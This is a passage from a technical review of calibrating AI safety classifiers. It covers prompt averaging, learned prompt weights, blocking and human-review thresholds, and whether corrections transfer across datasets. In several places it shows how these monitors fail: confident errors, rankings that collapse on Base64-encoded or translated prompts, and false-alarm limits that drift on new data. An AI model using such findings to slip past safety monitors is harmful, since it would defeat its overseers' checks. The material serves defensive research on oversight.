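| 3 | 1.02 | 0.66 to 1.28 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.64 to 1.11 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.64 to 1.02 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.91 | 13.5 |
| 15 | 0.68 | – | 13.6 |

Averaging over three prompts instead of one gave 60% of the reduction in NLL that averaging over all 15 gave. The benefit depended on which prompts were chosen, since some sets of three did better than all 15 and others did barely better than a good single prompt.

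The jump between seven and ten prompts suggests that a single unusual prompt may account for much of the gain. The chance that a random set includes any given prompt is 47% with seven prompts and 67% with ten, so the median set would start to include the unusual prompt somewhere between those sizes. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, an obvious candidate is the prompt that ranked inputs worse than chance but made fewer confident errors than the others.

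Such a prompt can lower NLL by keeping the average away from the extremes. If 14 prompts give a harmful input a score of 0.0001 and the fifteenth gives 0.30, the mean is 0.02, and the loss drops from 9.2 to 3.9. Mixing a small constant into a single prompt's score would have a similar effect without any extra queries. But this can't be the whole explanation, because for each format group, averaging only its five prompts also beat its NLL-selected prompt on at least 13 of the 14 pairs.

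### One well-chosen prompt can be enough

An operator with labelled examples can choose one prompt and correct its scores instead of averaging over prompts. Weng and colleagues chose the prompt and its correction together on the UnsafeBench training images, and corrected the 15-prompt mean in the same way. The table gives results on the UnsafeBench test set, averaged over the seven models.

| Scorer | Queries per input | NLL | ECE (%) |
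|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, uncorrected | 15 | 0.624 | 10.9 |
| One prompt, chosen together with its correction | 1 | 0.546 | 4.2 |
| Mean, corrected | 15 | 0.566 | 4.9 |

The single prompt had a lower NLL than the corrected mean for all seven models, and for six of them the difference was larger than sampling error would explain. The difference in ECE was clear for only one model. On HoliSafe-Bench, without refitting, the corrected mean had the lower NLL for six of the seven models.

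A fitted correction already removes most of the overconfidence, which takes away the main advantage of averaging. The results then depend on how well the scores separate harmful from safe inputs, and a plain average gives the weakest prompts as much influence as the best ones. Choosing the prompt and correction together also avoids the prompts that ranked inputs worse than chance. For Gemma-3-12B, this selected a prompt with a training AUROC of 0.79 instead of one with 0.37.

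In *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues proposed averaging scores over several prompts to reduce overconfidence in language models. Weng and colleagues report that Jiang's team also found that individual prompts with a temperature fitted to each dataset could have a lower ECE than the uncorrected average.

How well any of this carries over to trained guard models is unknown. Developers usually fine-tune a guard on one fixed template, so a reworded instruction may not match the format it learned. Even with the template fixed, a guard's score can change when the text it judges is reworded. When Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased responses, the scores of smaller guards were even less consistent than those of larger ones. An operator could keep the template and average scores over paraphrases of the text, but another model would have to write them,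 and a paraphrase may change how harmful the text is.

### Learning a weight for each prompt

Between averaging all the prompts and choosing one, an operator can learn a weight for each. Tonolini and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024, the Bayesian prompt ensemble. Its score is a weighted average:

p̄ = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K

The weights are positive and sum to one. The method chooses them to maximise

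Σ w_k L_k − Σ w_k log w_k

where L_k is the total log-likelihood that prompt k gives to the true labels of a small labelled set. The first term favours prompts with a low NLL. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are all equal. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w_k = e^(L_k) / (e^(L_1) + … + e^(L_K))

Because L_k is a total, the weights become more unequal as the labelled set grows. Suppose two prompts have NLLs of 0.60 and 0.70 per example. With five labelled examples, their weights are 62% and 38%. With 20 they are 88% and 12%, and with 200 the better prompt gets almost all the weight. With no labels, the method reduces to the plain average.

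A weakness of the formula is that it scores each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for whether the prompts make errors on different inputs. Averaging can beat the best single prompt because of those differences.

*Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to images. The researchers group images by visual similarity and learn separate prompt weights for each group, because a prompt about lighting may suit photographs better than abstract art. An image that resembles several groups gets a blend of their weights. They tested the method by having GPT-4o judge which of two generated images people prefer. The results below are for 10 prompts and 20 labelled examples.

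| Scorer | ECE (%) | NLL | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 26.0 | 1.00 | 66.7 |
| Prompt with the best accuracy on the labelled examples | 12.7 | 0.62 | 81.2 |
| Plain average | 14.2 | 0.47 | 80.4 |
| Bayesian prompt ensemble | 11.4 | 0.55 | 81.0 |
| Version with image groups | 9.1 | 0.43 | 82.0 |

The original Bayesian ensemble had a lower ECE than the plain average but a higher NLL, as would be expected if it puts most of its weight on a few prompts and loses some of the protection against confident errors. With 50 labelled examples, its ECE of 11.6% was close to the 12.1% of the best single prompt.

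The image groups may not be the main reason for the newer version's success, because ECE stayed at 9.0% or 9.1% with anywhere from four to 64 groups. Slyman and colleagues' printed formula counts the entropy term once for every labelled example, not once in total. A prompt's weight then depends on its average log-likelihood, and the two prompts in the example above would get weights of 52% and 48% however many labels there are. If their code follows the formula, these more even weights could account for part of the gain.

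Slyman and colleagues suggest using their method for content moderation, such as telling cartoon violence from photographs of real violence, but they didn't test this. Weng and colleagues list learned weights among the methods they left out. The results therefore show only that 20 labels can improve on a plain average when a strong model judges image preferences.

### Averaging over several models

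When one model scores several wordings of a prompt, the scores share many of that model's errors. Scores from different models might share fewer. In Zhang's experiment, the average Cohen's kappa between the 12 wordings was 0.62 when one model applied them all and 0.47 when they were split among three models. But disagreement alone doesn't show that the errors differ in a useful way, since one model may be stricter than another.

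The benefit of adding models depends on the correlation between their errors. If every pair of K models has an error correlation of ρ, the average is only as reliable as the average of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, nine models count as 1.8, and no number of models can count as more than two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this kind of ceiling for panels of language-model judges. Models from one developer are especially likely to share errors because they often share training data and methods. When Bellibatlu and colleagues stopped treating such models as independent, two of their four main claims no longer held.

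Shared errors can make a panel of models less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A safe-or-unsafe decision has only one wrong label, so models that misclassify the same input always give it the same label.

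Jensen's inequality still applies to an average over models, but a lower NLL doesn't mean the label is right. Suppose three guards give a harmful input scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. The mean score is 0.33, which has a loss of 1.1, while the three separate scores have an average loss of 2.5. The ensemble is less confident, but it still labels the input safe. If the third guard makes the same mistake as the others and also gives 0.03, averaging changes almost nothing.

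When one model correctly flags a dangerous response, averaging its score with the others can also hide the warning. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a panel that graded how safely chatbots respond to people in distress. On the most dangerous item, a response that didn't take a risk of self-harm seriously enough, one lenient judge helped pull the average crisis-handling grade above 3. The paper concludes that a more diverse panel reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge's failure to recognize the most serious cases.

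Averaging different guard models raises a further problem because their developers define unsafe content differently. In Hu's comparison of guards, ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful items and WildGuard missed 11%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a low score from it may mean that the content is outside its policy, but a plain average counts that score as evidence of safety. If WildGuard scores a harmful input of this kind at 0.95 and ShieldGemma scores it at 0.05, the mean is 0.50, which is a worse verdict than WildGuard's alone. An operator would have to leave a guard out of the average for harms it doesn't cover, which requires knowing the type of harm in advance.

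No one appears to have published ECE or NLL results for an ensemble of guard models. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, comes fairly close by averaging the ratings of three general-purpose judges. The ensemble ranked the tested systems in the same order as human raters, but a correct ranking is only weak evidence that a score of 0.9 on one input means a 90% chance of harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) observes that developers combine safeguards for language models without measuring whether their errors differ. Until someone measures this for guards, the case for averaging them rests on Jensen's inequality and on results from other tasks.

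### The cost in queries

Averaging over K prompts takes K queries for every input. Weng and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs to run one model on one benchmark with all 15 prompts, so a single prompt would take roughly two minutes. Running the queries in parallel limits the delay for users but does not reduce the total computation. If the input comes before the instruction, the model can process the input once and reuse that work for each prompt. Different models in an ensemble cannot share this work, and all of them have to stay loaded in memory.

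If a model is overconfident, using more prompts only when the first one is uncertain would save queries but miss many of the errors. For Gemma-3-12B on UnsafeBench, 94.5% of the median prompt's errors had a confidence above 0.9, so the system would rarely run more prompts on the inputs it had misclassified.

If learned weights give a few prompts nearly all the weight, the operator can drop the rest to reduce computation. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) instead trains a model to reproduce the output of Bayesian prompt ensembles. This moves the extra computation from use to training, but it isn't post-hoc recalibration because it changes the model's parameters.

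## What recalibration changes in decisions to block or review

An operator can use a guard's score to block everything above a threshold, to send uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer, or to estimate the risk that an input is harmful. Recalibration always changes the risk estimate. Its effect on blocking and review depends on the correction and on how the operator sets the cut-off.

| Correction | Blocking at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 | Blocking at a cut-off chosen again afterwards | Reviewing the least certain half | Score read as a risk |
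|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | same | same | same | changes |
| Shift in the log-odds, including Platt scaling | can change | same | can change | changes |
| Isotonic regression | can change | same except for ties | can change | changes |
| Averaging over prompts or models | can change | can change | can change | changes |

### Blocking under a false-alarm limit

Operators often choose a threshold that limits false alarms, for example the score that only 1% of safe validation examples exceed. A strictly increasing correction keeps the ranking of inputs, so it can't raise the share of harmful inputs that the guard catches under such a limit.

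Reasoning before the verdict can make this ranking worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a guard and ran it with and without written reasoning. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the reasoning version caught 76.9% but flagged 15.3% of safe items. Reasoning generally improved accuracy at that cut-off, so comparing accuracy alone would have favoured it.

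Chegini and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning after each token and measured the unsafe score to see where the confidence came from. For one safe prompt, the score rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average over many false alarms rose in the same way, so the model ended up about as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

An extreme case is the three-billion-parameter guard in Na's study, which reasons about text and images and gave 99.8% of its scores as zero or one. When held to a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about 10% of its recall. Na tested only one reasoning guard, but the result fits the pattern that Chegini and colleagues found across several models.

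Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 50 of 1,000 safe inputs and 800 of 1,000 harmful ones, and 0 to the rest. Blocking at 1 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, and the only stricter option is to block nothing. Recalibration can replace the 1 with 0.94, the true share of harmful inputs in that group, but all 850 inputs still share one score. To meet a 1% limit on the false-positive rate, the operator would have to block a random fifth of the group, which catches 16% of the harmful inputs. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) advise against calibration methods that sort scores into a few bins, because the choice among tied items is effectively random.

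Some ties are only due to rounding. Scores of 0.999999 and 0.9999999 both round to 1, but their log-odds are 13.8 and 16.1, so an operator who stores the logits may recover part of the ranking. This helps only if the recovered ranking tends to place unsafe inputs above safe ones. When Chegini and colleagues plotted the log-odds of another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, they found that reasoning had pushed more safe inputs into the highest range.

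Running the model differently can help where rescaling its scores can't. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. They also averaged its scores with and without reasoning on a different task, detecting answers that a source text doesn't support. On one dataset of Covid questions, recall at the same false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% for the average. They didn't report this average for safety classification.

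### Sending uncertain verdicts to a reviewer

For human review, wrong verdicts need to rank near the bottom by confidence. Hu tested this on Safety-Flag by ranking each model's verdicts and measuring the error rate among those that would remain automated. The last column, calculated from Hu's error rates, gives the share of each model's errors that a reviewer would see by checking the less confident half of its verdicts. A random half would contain about 50%.

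| Model | ECE before scaling (%) | Error on all items (%) | Error on the most confident 80% (%) | Error on the most confident half (%) | Errors in the other half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 8.4 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7 | 25.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 | 76 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7 | 32.2 | 29.0 | 24.7 | 62 |
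| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 46.4 | 43.3 | 33.2 | 64 |

Hu reports that reviewing half the items lowered the average error rate on the rest from 26% to 15%. ECE was a poor guide to which models would benefit from review. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same ECE, but OLMo's error rate on its most confident half was more than five times Qwen's. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE than OLMo, yet review cut Gemma's error rate by half. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the ECE of both Gemma and OLMo but could not change their error rates of 8.4% and 24.7%, respectively.

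For all six models, the confidence ratings that Hu asked for were better calibrated than the raw token probabilities but worse at ranking errors. OLMo's ratings had an ECE of only 4.0%, but its error rate on automated items, averaged over every possible split between automation and review, was 30.5% with the ratings and 24.6% with the token probabilities. Among dedicated guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had similar ECEs (15.5% and 17.8%), but their average error rates on automated items were 9.4% and 17.4%.

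Part of OLMo's problem is that the same confidence score corresponds to different error rates on different datasets. When Hu took the most confident half of each dataset separately, OLMo's error rate fell from 24.7% to 19.3%. Fitting a separate temperature to each source, which Hu did not test, might achieve some of this gain because it can reorder items from different sources. OLMo's false-alarm and miss rates also imply that about 82% of its "unsafe" verdicts were right but only about 63% of its "safe" ones. Adding an intercept, which Hu did not test either, might help by shifting the log-odds towards "unsafe", which would put more of the doubtful "safe" verdicts in the review queue.

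Na's single-pass guard, ResponseGuard, started with a better ranking of cases by confidence. Referring the least confident half for review lowered the error rate from 17.2% to 5.5% on the remaining cases. Na credits the guard's good calibration, but the result depends on the order of its scores. Temperature scaling preserves that order, so it would have left the 5.5% unchanged.

Rabanser and Papernot found the same on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but barely improved the choice of which predictions to accept. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice the most, because it reordered the predictions. Temperature scaling can slightly reorder predictions by confidence when there are many classes, but not when there are only two.

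### Fixed review cut-offs

Temperature scaling does change the queue if the operator refers everything below a fixed confidence and doesn't update the cut-off. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule in *SafeRoute*, sending inputs from Llama Guard 3 1B to the larger 8B version when the small guard was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy and set the cut-off at 0.5 bits, which is equivalent to referring every verdict with a confidence below 0.89. A referral counted as useful only if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right. The F1 score below combines the share of referrals that were useful with the share of possible useful referrals that the rule made.

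| Referral rule | Mean F1 over six datasets |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.347 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.166 |
| After contextual calibration | 0.295 |
| After batch calibration | 0.202 |
| SafeRoute, a trained router | 0.496 |

All three corrections made referral worse, probably because they sent too many inputs to the large guard. On WildGuardMix, only 5.1% of items needed referral, so referring everything would give an F1 of about 0.10. The rule with temperature scaling scored 0.105. Lowering the confidence cut-off to match the new scores would restore the original set of referrals, but Lee and colleagues kept it fixed.

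The trained router did better on average because it used the small guard's internal representation of the input, which contains information that the final score leaves out. Even if the small guard is perfectly calibrated, its score doesn't show whether the large guard would do better. Both guards may get an uncertain input wrong, in which case referring it to the large guard uses more compute without correcting the error.

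In a study outside content safety, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) did update the threshold after each correction. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, they trained a classifier to decide when a simple decision tree could replace a more accurate model made of 1,500 trees. They used 35 datasets of numerical predictions and counted the simple tree as acceptable if its error was at most one unit larger than the accurate model's. They chose each new threshold so that, with 90% confidence, no more than 20% of the cases given to the simple tree would break this limit.

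Isotonic regression gave the best calibration, lowering ECE from 18.4% to 4.8%, but the share of cases given to the simple tree fell from 44.6% to 39.8%. Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 7.1% and the share to 42.1%. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, lowered ECE to 6.0% and the share also to 42.1%. A perfect classifier could have used the simple tree in 74% of cases. Uddin and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to weak ranking, since the classifier's AUROC was only 0.58.

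The small drops are surprising, because a strictly increasing correction with a newly chosen threshold should leave the share unchanged. Ties can explain the drop for isotonic regression. For the other two methods, the fitted curve may have sloped downward on datasets where the classifier ranked cases no better than chance, but Uddin and colleagues don't report whether it did.

### Reading the score as a risk

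Recalibration matters most when someone acts on the probability itself. Even then, the overall expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a large difference between harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, because it was highly confident on both but judged 92% of the harmful items correctly and only 15% of the benign ones. The pattern was reversed for OLMo-2-7B, whose ECE was 31% on harmful items and 6% on benign ones.

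The overall ECE therefore depends on the share of inputs that are harmful. Half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful. If only 5% were harmful and Llama-3.1-8B behaved the same way within the harmful and harmless groups, its ECE would rise from 37% to about 69%.

The split figures are useful for finding such problems, but they shouldn't be a target. If 100 inputs all have an unsafe score of 0.8 and 80 of them are harmful, the guard is perfectly calibrated on them. But it labels all 100 unsafe with 80% confidence, so it is always right on the harmful inputs, for an ECE of 20%, and always wrong on the benign ones, for an ECE of 80%. A large gap between the two groups mainly shows which kind of error the guard makes. Changing that requires a different threshold or a different model.

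### From probabilities to costs

The best threshold depends on how common harm is and how much each error costs. Hu combines these in one formula:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the prevalence, FA the false-positive rate, Miss the share of harmful inputs the guard lets through, and λ the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. The table applies the formula to traffic in which 5% of inputs are harmful, using the error rates Hu measured. The last row adds the option of blocking nothing, which Hu doesn't consider.

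| Option | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 | 0.120 | 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6 | 8.7 | 0.181 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 | 0.262 | 0.296 |
| Block nothing | 0 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.500 |

For OLMo with λ = 1, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.120. Blocking nothing has a lower expected loss, so Hu's conclusion that OLMo is the best choice when harmful content is rare holds only among the models, with both kinds of error weighted equally. At this prevalence, OLMo is never the best option, because blocking nothing has a lower expected loss if λ is below about 4.1, and Qwen2.5-32B does if λ is above about 3.7.

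Temperature scaling changes none of these costs, because they all assume a cut-off of 0.5. Its benefit is that it helps the operator find a better cut-off. If an input has a probability p of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of pλ and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the operator should block anything with more than a 9% chance of being harmful, where that chance is the probability in real traffic. If the score is calibrated to a balanced benchmark instead, the equivalent cut-off after prevalence correction is 0.66.

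Raw scores can't be used this way if they are overconfident. Hu's fitted temperature for Qwen2.5-32B was 5.9, so a calibrated score of 0.66 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.98. An operator who applied the 0.66 cut-off to the raw scores would also block everything between 0.66 and 0.98, where the calibrated risk is too low to justify blocking. With enough labelled data, the operator could find the right raw cut-off by comparing the losses from errors at each candidate, but would have to repeat the search whenever λ or the prevalence changed. With calibrated scores, a new cut-off takes only a short calculation, as long as the fitted temperature still suits the traffic.

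## Whether a fitted correction carries over to another dataset

Operators often have to fit a correction on a public benchmark and then use it on different traffic. The new inputs may cover other topics, be labelled under different rules or include a different share of harmful items. The fitted temperature or intercept stays the same, so it may correct too much, too little or in the wrong direction.

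### Three ways new data can break a score

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three failures. The ranking can fail, so that harmful inputs no longer tend to score above safe ones. The probabilities can become miscalibrated while the ranking holds. A threshold chosen on the old data can also fail even when both the ranking and the probabilities are sound.

The threshold failure is the least obvious. Suppose 5% of the safe prompts in a benchmark score above 0.3, and an operator blocks everything above 0.3. Real traffic might contain more borderline prompts, both safe and harmful. A score of 0.4 can still mean a 40% chance of harm, but if 15% of safe prompts now score above 0.3, the operator gets three times the intended false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold fixes this. If the probabilities are also wrong, an increasing correction that suits the new data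 can repair them, but no increasing correction can repair a failed ranking.

Luo and colleagues tested a detector that reads the internal activations of a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B, instead of a guard model's verdict. They inserted three learned vectors near the start of the prompt and recorded the attention weights between those vectors and the prompt's last token. A classifier built from decision trees turned these weights into a harmfulness score. They trained it on 2,000 BeaverTails examples, fitted Platt scaling on other BeaverTails examples, and applied the same slope and intercept to every other dataset. The results show how a correction behaves on new datasets, but the errors may differ in size for guard models.

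| Test data | AUROC | Slope the raw scores needed | ECE, raw (%) | ECE with the BeaverTails correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New BeaverTails prompts | 0.985 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| English, translated away and back | 0.987 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 17.1 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.32 | 20.3 | 6.5 |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreak-style prompts) | 0.850 | 0.51 | 36.6 | 14.6 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.43 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
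| French translation | 0.778 | 0.42 | 23.2 | 12.3 |
| Base64 encoding | 0.507 | 0.02 | 70.8 | 28.3 |
| Japanese translation | 0.228 | −0.81 | 47.9 | 34.0 |

The slope column gives the value of a that a new Platt fit on each dataset would produce. Comparing the slopes before and after correction shows that the BeaverTails fit used a value of about 0.51. That was right for WildJailbreak, but it left the scores on the paraphrases overconfident because the correct value there was 0.32. The correct value for the English prompts was 0.76, so the correction made their scores underconfident and quadrupled their ECE, even though the ranking was almost perfect.

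WildJailbreak still had an ECE of 14.6% with the right slope, so the intercept was probably wrong. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the data so that harmful and safe prompts counted equally, the uncorrected ECE fell from 36.6% to 14.9%, so part of the error came from the proportion of harmful prompts. An operator who knew that proportion could remove some of this error by adjusting the intercept.

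The last two rows show ranking failures. Base64 rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, and the detector could no longer tell harmful prompts from safe ones. The correction lowered ECE only by making uninformative scores less extreme. In Japanese, harmful prompts tended to score lower than safe ones, which Luo and colleagues attribute to translation software that made the prompts resemble each other. Only a correction that reversed the order of the scores could fix this, and an operator would need labelled Japanese prompts to know that the order was wrong.

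The encoding test also shows that a ranking can easily look better than it is. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, because the encoding alone distinguished the harmful prompts from the safe ones. AUROC dropped to about 0.5 when they encoded the safe prompts too.

Good results on familiar data also did not predict good results on other datasets. Two linear classifiers matched the decision trees on BeaverTails, with an AUROC of about 0.98, but their averages over the shifted datasets fell to 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the trees.

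On WildJailbreak, the classifier ranked prompts fairly well, but a cut-off of 0.5 on the raw score gave an F1 of only 0.56. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) With the correction fitted on BeaverTails, the same cut-off gave 0.67, close to the best possible 0.68. The correction therefore put the threshold in nearly the right place, although the probabilities were still poor.

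### One temperature on many datasets

For dedicated guard models, the main evidence is the temperature that Liu and colleagues fitted for each guard on XSTest and then used on every other dataset. It seems to help slightly on average across all seven prompt sets, but that average includes the XSTest examples used to choose the temperature. The right half of the table leaves XSTest out.

| Guard model | Prompt ECE, all seven sets (%) | With XSTest temperature (%) | Prompt ECE, without XSTest (%) | With XSTest temperature (%) |
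|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 15.6 |

Without XSTest, the original Llama Guard's ECE improves by 0.7 points instead of 2.2, and three of the six guards get worse. Average ECE across the six guards rises from 22.0% to 22.1%. On XSTest, ECE falls for every guard, including a drop from 20.5% to 9.4% for the original Llama Guard.

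Individual changes were larger than the averages and went in both directions. All six guards improved on the Aegis prompts, by up to 5.9 points. On ToxicChat, four of the six got worse, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive's ECE rose from 8.2% to 14.9%.

The same temperatures did better on responses, where average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards. Much of the gain came from one dataset, the HarmBench responses, so the right half of this table excludes that dataset.

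| Guard model | Response ECE, all four sets (%) | With XSTest temperature (%) | Response ECE, without HarmBench (%) | With XSTest temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 26.1 | 24.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 19.4 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 19.1 |
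| HarmBench-Llama | 28.0 | 26.2 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 17.8 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 20.9 |

For Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the whole improvement comes from HarmBench. Llama Guard 2's ECE fell from 24.9% to 14.1% on HarmBench but changed by only 0.1 points on BeaverTails. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this difference. They also don't explain how they fitted a temperature for responses on XSTest, even though they describe XSTest as a set of prompts.

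MD-Judge had the lowest average ECE of the nine guards, and the temperature increased its ECE on all four response sets, including from 7.7% to 13.0% on WildGuardMix. Based on confidence plots for WildGuardMix and HarmBench, Liu and colleagues identify MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards as the models that are not generally overconfident. A temperature above 1 can easily make such a model underconfident, which may explain the increases. The two Aegis guards also had the largest ECE increases on prompts when XSTest is excluded.

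The share of harmful items seems to matter as well. The temperature fitted on XSTest made 10 of 15 results worse on the two mostly harmless sets, ToxicChat and the WildGuardMix responses. It improved 22 of 27 results on the three response sets with roughly equal shares of harmful and harmless items. Confident false alarms on XSTest's safe but dangerous-looking prompts would raise the fitted temperature, and mostly harmless data with fewer such prompts would need a lower one.

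Liu and colleagues see the results as confirming that overconfidence is shared across datasets, and the response results partly support this. But the amount clearly differs between datasets, and using a single temperature means treating it as the same. This is consistent with the earlier result that temperatures fitted on WildGuardMix itself worked better there.

### Corrections moved between image benchmarks

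Weng and colleagues tested whether corrections with an intercept carry over to another dataset. They chose and fitted everything on UnsafeBench's training images, then applied it unchanged to HoliSafe-Bench. One scorer used a single prompt per model, and the other averaged 15 prompts. The constant score is again the training prevalence, 0.403.

| Scorer | NLL, UnsafeBench test | NLL, HoliSafe-Bench | ECE, UnsafeBench test (%) | ECE, HoliSafe-Bench (%) |
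|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-prompt mean, uncorrected | 0.624 | 0.743 | 10.9 | 16.3 |
| Single prompt, corrected | 0.546 | 0.680 | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| 15-prompt mean, corrected | 0.566 | 0.651 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Constant | 0.666 | 0.685 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

On HoliSafe-Bench, the correction still lowered the mean's NLL for five of the seven models, left it unchanged for MiniCPM-V-4.5 and raised it slightly for Llama 3.2. But the advantage over the constant was much smaller than on UnsafeBench. The single prompt's NLL was 18% lower than the constant's on UnsafeBench and less than 1% lower on HoliSafe-Bench. The corrected mean's advantage fell from 15% to 5%.

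Prevalence can't explain much of this loss, since the two benchmarks have similar shares of unsafe items. The difference in content is a likelier cause, because HoliSafe-Bench adds a text query to each image. Weng and colleagues also had to reword their prompts slightly for the second task, so the instructions differed as well as the inputs.

A low ECE on UnsafeBench did not guarantee a low ECE on HoliSafe-Bench. Gemma-3-12B's single prompt had the lowest ECE of the seven on UnsafeBench (2.2%) but the highest on HoliSafe-Bench (22.0%). Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE rose only from 3.9% to 6.4%.

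Weng and colleagues recommend correcting the 15-prompt mean when the deployment data may differ from the fitting data. In their results, the corrected mean transferred better than the corrected single prompt, but averaging may not be the only reason. They used isotonic regression on the single prompt for Gemma-3-12B and Llama 3.2, and Platt scaling everywhere else. Those two models had the largest ECE gaps between the single prompt and the mean on HoliSafe-Bench, 11.1 and 5.1 points. For the other five models, which used Platt scaling for both, the mean's advantage was between 0.4 and 2.5 points. Isotonic regression is flexible enough that it can fit details of one benchmark that don't recur in another, so an operator expecting a shift has an extra reason to prefer Platt scaling.

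### False-alarm limits that move

A correction that improves probabilities on new data may not keep false alarms under a set limit. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of safe training images. On new UnsafeBench images, these thresholds flagged 5.1% of safe items with the corrected single prompt and 6.0% with the corrected mean. On HoliSafe-Bench, they flagged 19.5% and 17.4%, respectively.

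The uncorrected mean also flagged 17.4%, as expected when a correction keeps the order of the scores. Weng and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected means at matching thresholds and found that all 127,428 decisions were the same.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With the corrected single prompt, the false-positive rate on HoliSafe-Bench was 0.6% for Llama 3.2 and 31.2% for Gemma-3-12B. Llama's rate was low partly because isotonic regression gave groups of images the same score. Using the full 5% allowance would have required splitting one of these groups, so the pipeline flagged only 2.5% of safe images even in training.

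The extra false alarms also made detection look better than it was. The mean caught 40.7% of unsafe items on HoliSafe-Bench, compared with 29.7% on UnsafeBench. When Weng and colleagues used the HoliSafe-Bench labels to hold the mean's false-positive rate at 5%, it caught 21.2%.

A threshold set on one dataset can also flag too few prompts on another. Luo and colleagues used 500 safe BeaverTails examples to set a threshold meant to flag 1% of safe prompts. It flagged 1.2% of other safe BeaverTails prompts but only 0.2% of the safe prompts in WildJailbreak. It caught 3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, while a threshold set on WildJailbreak would have caught 25%.

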